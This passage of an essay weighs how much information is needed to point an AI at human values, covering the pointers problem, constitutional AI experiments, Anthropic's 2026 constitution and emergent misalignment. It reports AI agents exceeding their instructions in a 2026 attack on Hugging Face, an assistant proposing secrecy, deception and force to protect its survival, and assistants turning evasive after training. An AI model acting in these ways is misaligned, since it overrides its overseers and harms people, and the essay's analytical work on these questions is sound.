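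Training examples could correct this if they included cases where the good answer differs from the flattering one, but in those cases the flattering answer gets the higher rating by definition. Goodness therefore has to be easier to refer to than similar goals, not merely easy, or the developers need some evidence of goodness other than approval.

People also disagree about whether current models care about human preferences. One of Barnett's commenters objected to the confident claim that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and has none of its own, and asked what knowledge of the model's inner workings could justify that confidence. Vojta Kovarik thought that current models do care about people's preferences, but that the difficulty has always been getting powerful systems to care robustly. By this he meant that they care about nothing else that could interfere, apply their concern correctly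 in new situations, and keep it under much stronger optimisation. He would become more optimistic if nobody could talk a model out of its rules even when it had no extra filters.

The evidence from 2026 supports Kovarik's way of putting it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July often knew they were exceeding their instructions, so they had the concept of authorisation. But others refused to join in, so what a model knows about right and wrong has some effect on what it does.

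In another comment on Barnett's post, someone who appears to be Yudkowsky argues that language models have the wrong concepts for specifying an AI's values. He says a sensible designer would want corrigibility or low impact, rather than putting a model's idea of human moral discourse in charge of a galaxy, and that these concepts are missing from the training text because people don't have such values. Someone replied that the text does contain them, because people write about them. The reply seems right, since a model can easily have the concept of a paperclip maximiser even though nobody wants to be one. But there is far more writing about kindness than about corrigibility, and a concept learned from a few thousand technical discussions may be vague in the cases that matter.

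### The pointers problem

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks that pointing to values is conceptually harder than anything about the values themselves. In *The Pointers Problem*, he starts from the fact that people mostly care about things they infer and cannot sense directly. A woman wants her friends to be happy, and it isn't enough for them to look happy. She may hope that someone who went missing ten years ago is living a good life, though she will never find out. Statisticians call inferred quantities of this kind latent variables. Wentworth treats her as an agent who chooses actions to maximise

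$$E[\,U(X)\,]$$

where $X$ stands for the latent variables in her own world model, and the expectation is also hers. An AI that wants to help her has a different and better model of the world. For each of her variables, it has to find out what in the world corresponds to it, if anything does.

Sometimes nothing in the world corresponds to the concept a goal refers to, as with Tegmark's goal about souls or Wentworth's example of someone who values the happiness of ghosts. The concept of a tree is easier, because even an alien with a very different world model would notice that the same pattern occurs all over the Earth, and that studying one tree tells you something about the others.

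The AI could avoid the question by showing her pictures of possible worlds and asking her to rank them. If one of these worlds contains a genocide in a remote country that the pictures don't show, she will rank it as highly as a similar world without the genocide. If she marks down worlds whose newspapers show mass graves, the AI may conclude that she wants mass killings kept out of the news. It could ask her to rank its actions instead, but she would have to predict their results, and some of those results may not fit into her understanding of the world at all. Wentworth's example is a premodern thinker who has to judge genetic engineering.

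A language model helps with part of this. It was trained on people's own descriptions of the world, so it probably has variables close to the ones people use, including one for ghosts. The designers don't have to guess which concepts people think in, but they still need a rule for connecting those concepts to the world. A model could contain everything people have written about ghosts and still not settle what to do for someone who values the ghosts' happiness. Barnett's function also has the same weakness as the pictures, because GPT-4 judges descriptions, and an agent that writes its own descriptions can leave out the genocide.

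### What happens when the model learns more

A short reference works only if what it refers to stays in place. If a machine reorganises its disk, the same file number may open a different file. Similarly, further training can change a neural network so that the pattern that used to stand for "what is good for people" stands for something slightly different. One of Barnett's commenters thought people should be asking how well a model's knowledge of values holds up as it keeps learning and meets unfamiliar situations, and complained that almost nobody was.

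The designers could keep a frozen copy of the old model and have the agent consult it. The meaning of "good" would then stay fixed, but the copy would gain no knowledge after they froze it. A more advanced agent might describe its plans in terms that were absent from the copy's training data, leaving the copy in the position of Wentworth's premodern thinker.

If the concept instead changes along with the model, someone has to decide which changes are improvements. Doctors once counted a person as dead when her heart stopped. They revised that definition after learning to restart hearts, and most people would say that doctors now understand death better. The old definition didn't include a rule for revising it, so doctors relied on the concept's purpose, which was to help them know when to stop trying to save someone. An agent that had only the old definition, and not its purpose, would have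 no reason to prefer this revision to any other.

### Training a model on one principle

Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, tested how far a single sentence can go. They worked at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and used a method in which a written list of principles, called a constitution, replaces many human judgements:

1. A model writes two answers to each of a large number of questions.
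2. A feedback model reads the question, the two answers and one principle, and estimates how likely each answer is to be the better one.
3. A preference model learns from these estimates to give any answer a score.
4. The assistant learns, by trial and reward, to write answers that score highly.

The single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity", was written as nine questions with much the same meaning, such as which answer someone who deeply loves humanity would prefer. The questions total about a kilobyte of text, and the feedback model got one at random each time. Kundu and colleagues compared this with a constitution that had four principles for each of five specific faults: stated desires for power, self-preservation and self-replication; a taste for risk; and a model's insistence on an identity of its own.

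The researchers tested the preference models on nine sets of about a thousand questions each. One question asked whether the assistant would say that it ought to shape the political and economic world to serve its own goals, and the preference model should have scored "no" higher. On some sets, the model based on the general principle did almost as well as those based on principles written for the purpose. It did worst on self-identity, where it preferred the harmless answer nearly 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Although it had not been trained on ordinary harmful answers, it recognised them better than a preference model trained on human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness.

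Kundu and colleagues trained preference models of 6.4, 13, 22, 52 and 175 billion weights on the same data. On the nine sets of questions, the general principle seemed to work only at 175 billion, though smaller models were already fairly good at spotting ordinary harm. This is roughly what we would expect if a short reference works only for a system that has already learned enough to follow it.

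They then trained whole assistants. The best one learned from both the general principle and human judgements of helpfulness. Crowdworkers rated it nearly as harmless as an assistant trained on Anthropic's earlier, more detailed constitution, and it was much less likely to say it wanted power or survival. When asked how it would protect something essential to its survival, an assistant trained only to be helpful suggested secrecy, deception and, if necessary, force. The new assistant said it would not deceive or harm anyone just to survive. A version trained on the principle without the helpfulness judgements became evasive after about 250 training steps.

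People contributed more than the kilobyte. They also wrote 44 sample questions and some worked examples of the labelling. The feedback model made the 97,706 comparisons about what is good for humanity, so those added no further human judgement, but the best assistant used another 97,706 comparisons in which people judged helpfulness. All the assistants started from a model that human feedback had already made fairly helpful.

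The experiment is also weaker evidence about terminal values than about concepts. It measured what the assistants said, and Kundu and colleagues are careful not to infer that they wanted anything. On many questions about beliefs and politics, the new assistants answered "no" to everything, apparently because they had learned to deny having opinions. Still, the models in this 2023 experiment, though primitive by current standards, could derive a wide range of acceptable behaviour from one sentence without anyone spelling out the details.

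Kundu and colleagues thought that their approach had "a potentially huge problem" because it leaves the meaning of "good for humanity" up to the model. That meaning presumably depends on the text the model was trained on, and will vary with language and period. A model might seem harmless and then fail in ways nobody had predicted. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) adds that the model may favour views that are common in its training data, and that this would be hard to notice before people start using the model.

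Other researchers have kept using the idea. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) and *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) both compare their own rules for robots with other constitutions, including "Do what is best for humanity". *C3AI* (2025) shortens a constitution less drastically, by selecting 15 of Anthropic's 58 principles and training a model on them.

### Why Anthropic wrote a longer constitution

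Anthropic moved in the opposite direction, publishing a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) puts its length at over 35,000 tokens (words or fragments of words). A similar document had already become public by accident late in 2025, when a user, Richard Weiss, got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long document about its own values. The document wasn't in the instructions the model receives at the start of a conversation, so the model had evidently absorbed it in training, and Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed this.

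The constitution is about 140 kilobytes long, assuming about four characters per token. That is close to the 120 kilobytes guessed for Byrnes's pseudocode and about 1/700 of Dearnaley's lower figure for human values. If each letter of English carries one bit of information, a reader who already knows the language gets only about 18 kilobytes of information from the constitution.

Anthropic says its previous constitution was a list of separate principles, and that it now thinks a model needs to understand why people want it to behave in certain ways. Fortune (2026) quotes a spokesperson saying that models should "generalize and apply broad principles rather than mechanically follow specific rules". In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic says it wants Claude to understand its situation well enough to work out for itself any rule Anthropic might write. Anthropic grants that rules can make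 a model more predictable. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that the document keeps some absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to make biological weapons, and that Anthropic uses it directly in training, both to generate text and to rank answers.

Even if a language model has already learned what goodness is, Claude's makers need 35,000 tokens to explain what they want. One reason is that human writing contains many ideas of goodness. A Stoic, a utilitarian and a company lawyer would give different advice about the same letter, so a model that can imitate all three has to be told whose standards to use. Another reason is that Claude's situation is new. No earlier writer had to explain how to behave when talking to millions of strangers at once without being able to check who they are.

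Giving reasons also makes a document longer, but it can save words elsewhere. The rule "Never tell a user how to pick a lock" is short, but a model following it would refuse to help someone locked out of her own house. If the document explains that the point is to avoid helping burglars, the model can handle her request, a locksmith's apprentice's, and many other cases the document doesn't list.

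So the constitution is evidence against the idea that one word is enough in practice. It is also good evidence that the model supplies most of the meaning, because 140 kilobytes would be far too little to explain honesty or harm to a machine that had no concept of either. Kundu and colleagues reached a similar view in 2023, finding that the general principle accounted for much of the improvement in behavior and that detailed principles gave finer control over particular harms.

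### Narrow training with broad effects

Researchers have found signs that language models contain a general concept of good and bad. Much of the evidence comes from work on emergent misalignment, in which training a model to misbehave in one narrow way makes it misbehave in many others. According to a commenter on Gunnar Zarncke's *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* (2026), the models behave as if they had a concept of general evil that connects writing bad code with giving false medical advice and supporting Hitler. Often, one or a few directions inside the model control all of this behaviour.

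A "direction" here is a pattern in the numbers that a language model passes from one layer of its network to the next. There may be 4,000 of these numbers at any point, and a direction specifies how much to raise or lower each one. Researchers can measure how strongly the pattern is present while the model works on a question. They can also add or remove it and see whether the model's answers change.

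These findings suggest that goodness is easy to refer to in such a model. Training only on computer code would hardly change a model's answers about Hitler unless the model already connected the two. The same commenter raises the possibility of emergent alignment, in which a model that learns to behave well in many areas would also behave well in the rest.

But if a concept takes little information to specify, it may also take little to reverse. If a model places good and evil at opposite ends of one line, they differ only in sign, which is one bit. A reversed sign would be a smaller error than the lost telephone digit Yudkowsky worried about, but with a worse result. The range of the bad behaviour is also a little suspicious. People who write careless code on purpose don't usually admire Hitler, though a crudely written villain might do both. The model may have learned how human writing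 groups good and bad characters, which isn't quite the same as learning what is good.

### How many dimensions human preferences have

Zarncke quotes two other studies, which suggest that a few directions also capture much of what people prefer in a model's answers. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) uses a standard statistical method to rank directions by how much the data vary along them. The method produced 2,048 directions, and among the first hundred, most of those that predicted people's preferences well came before the fortieth. *Alignment is Localized* examines what training on human preferences changes inside a model. Keeping only four components, which held about 15 per cent of the variation, reproduced nearly the whole effect of the training.

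Zarncke argues that machines can learn human values only because those values have few dimensions. He thinks evolution compressed human motivation into a small number of channels, such as those in Byrnes's steering system, and that this compression also made people inconsistent. He uses a formula by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng about learning from demonstrations to show how much having few dimensions helps.

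Their setting is a learner that watches an expert, such as a driver. The expert's reward is a weighted sum of $k$ features, which for a driver might include speed, comfort and distance from other cars. The learner doesn't know the weights, but it can work out how much of each feature the expert gets on average and try to match that. Abbeel and Ng prove that the following number of demonstrations $m$ is enough:

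$$m\ \ge\ \frac{2k}{\big(\epsilon(1-\gamma)\big)^{2}}\,\ln\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the allowed error, and $\delta$ is the chance of exceeding it. The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much the future counts. At 0.9 the learner effectively looks about 10 steps ahead, and at 0.99 about 100. The number of features, $k$, appears twice. Small errors in all $k$ averages add up, so each average must be more precise when there are more of them, which gives the $k$ in front. All $k$ averages must also be right at the same time, which puts another $k$ inside the logarithm.

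Zarncke sets $\epsilon$ at 0.1 and $\delta$ at 0.05, and compares values with 10 dimensions to values with 1,000:

| Demonstrations that are enough | 10 dimensions | 1,000 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Looking about 10 steps ahead | 1.2 million | 210 million |
| Looking about 100 steps ahead | 120 million | 21 billion |

Having fewer dimensions reduces the number of demonstrations needed from 21 billion to 120 million, a factor of about 180, which Zarncke rounds to 200. If each demonstration has 100 steps and each step takes one second, 21 billion demonstrations would take about 1,400 waking lifetimes, and 120 million would take eight. Zarncke writes that "we are doomed" if complex values need at least 20 billion samples, and that the smaller number might be manageable.

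The formula doesn't support the first half of that claim, because it gives a number of demonstrations that is always enough but doesn't show that a learner with fewer would fail. Perhaps a good learner could manage 1,000 dimensions with far fewer than 21 billion demonstrations, particularly if it had already read what people say about their values. Zarncke, who spent a few hours on the work, is confident about the direction of the effect but not about the numbers. He suggests asking people to compare pairs of options and testing how well a model predicts their later answers. If human values have about ten dimensions, the predictions should stop improving much after roughly 150 comparisons.

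### The elephant objection

The formula also omits the information needed to define the features. Ten weights at 16 bits each take up 20 bytes, but those 20 bytes specify a set of values only for a learner that already knows what the ten features are. If one of the features is "the user is flourishing", most of the information is in the definition of that feature.

Another commenter on Zarncke's post makes the same point about the directions inside language models. A model probably also has only one direction, or very few, for elephants, but you couldn't explain elephants to an alien who had never heard of them by sending it a single 16-bit number. The number is meaningful within the model because the model has already learned about trunks, ivory and circuses. The direction for goodness likewise shows where the model places things on a scale it has already learned, but not how complicated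 that scale is.

The commenter who had brought up emergent misalignment accepted this, and now said that the model's idea of goodness must be in the weights that the direction activates, because these connect goodness to everything else the model knows. But he thought the idea couldn't be enormous, because some models have only 8 billion weights, which take up 8 gigabytes at one byte each. A decent approximation of goodness must therefore fit into 8 gigabytes, along with everything else those models know. He also guessed that fewer than ten components would account for most of the variation in how people rate actions. In a later comment, somebody granted that the description of each dimension could be long, "but not arbitrarily high".

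The objection is right about the directions, but the reply still gives a useful upper bound of eight gigabytes on the length of a rough notion of goodness, one only as good as a small language model's. That figure comes from existing machines and falls within Dearnaley's range for human values. A notion fit to guide a superintelligence could be longer.

A designer can therefore get two very different lengths for the same goal, depending on whether she counts the model's weights. A direction of 4,000 numbers takes 8 kilobytes at two bytes each, and the weights that give it a meaning take up to 8 gigabytes, a million times as much. If she is worried that the goal won't fit, she can count only the 8 kilobytes, because the machine needs the weights anyway to understand the world. But if she wants a compact goal so that people can check it, the short reference helps very little, because what the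 machine will pursue depends on the 8 gigabytes of weights.
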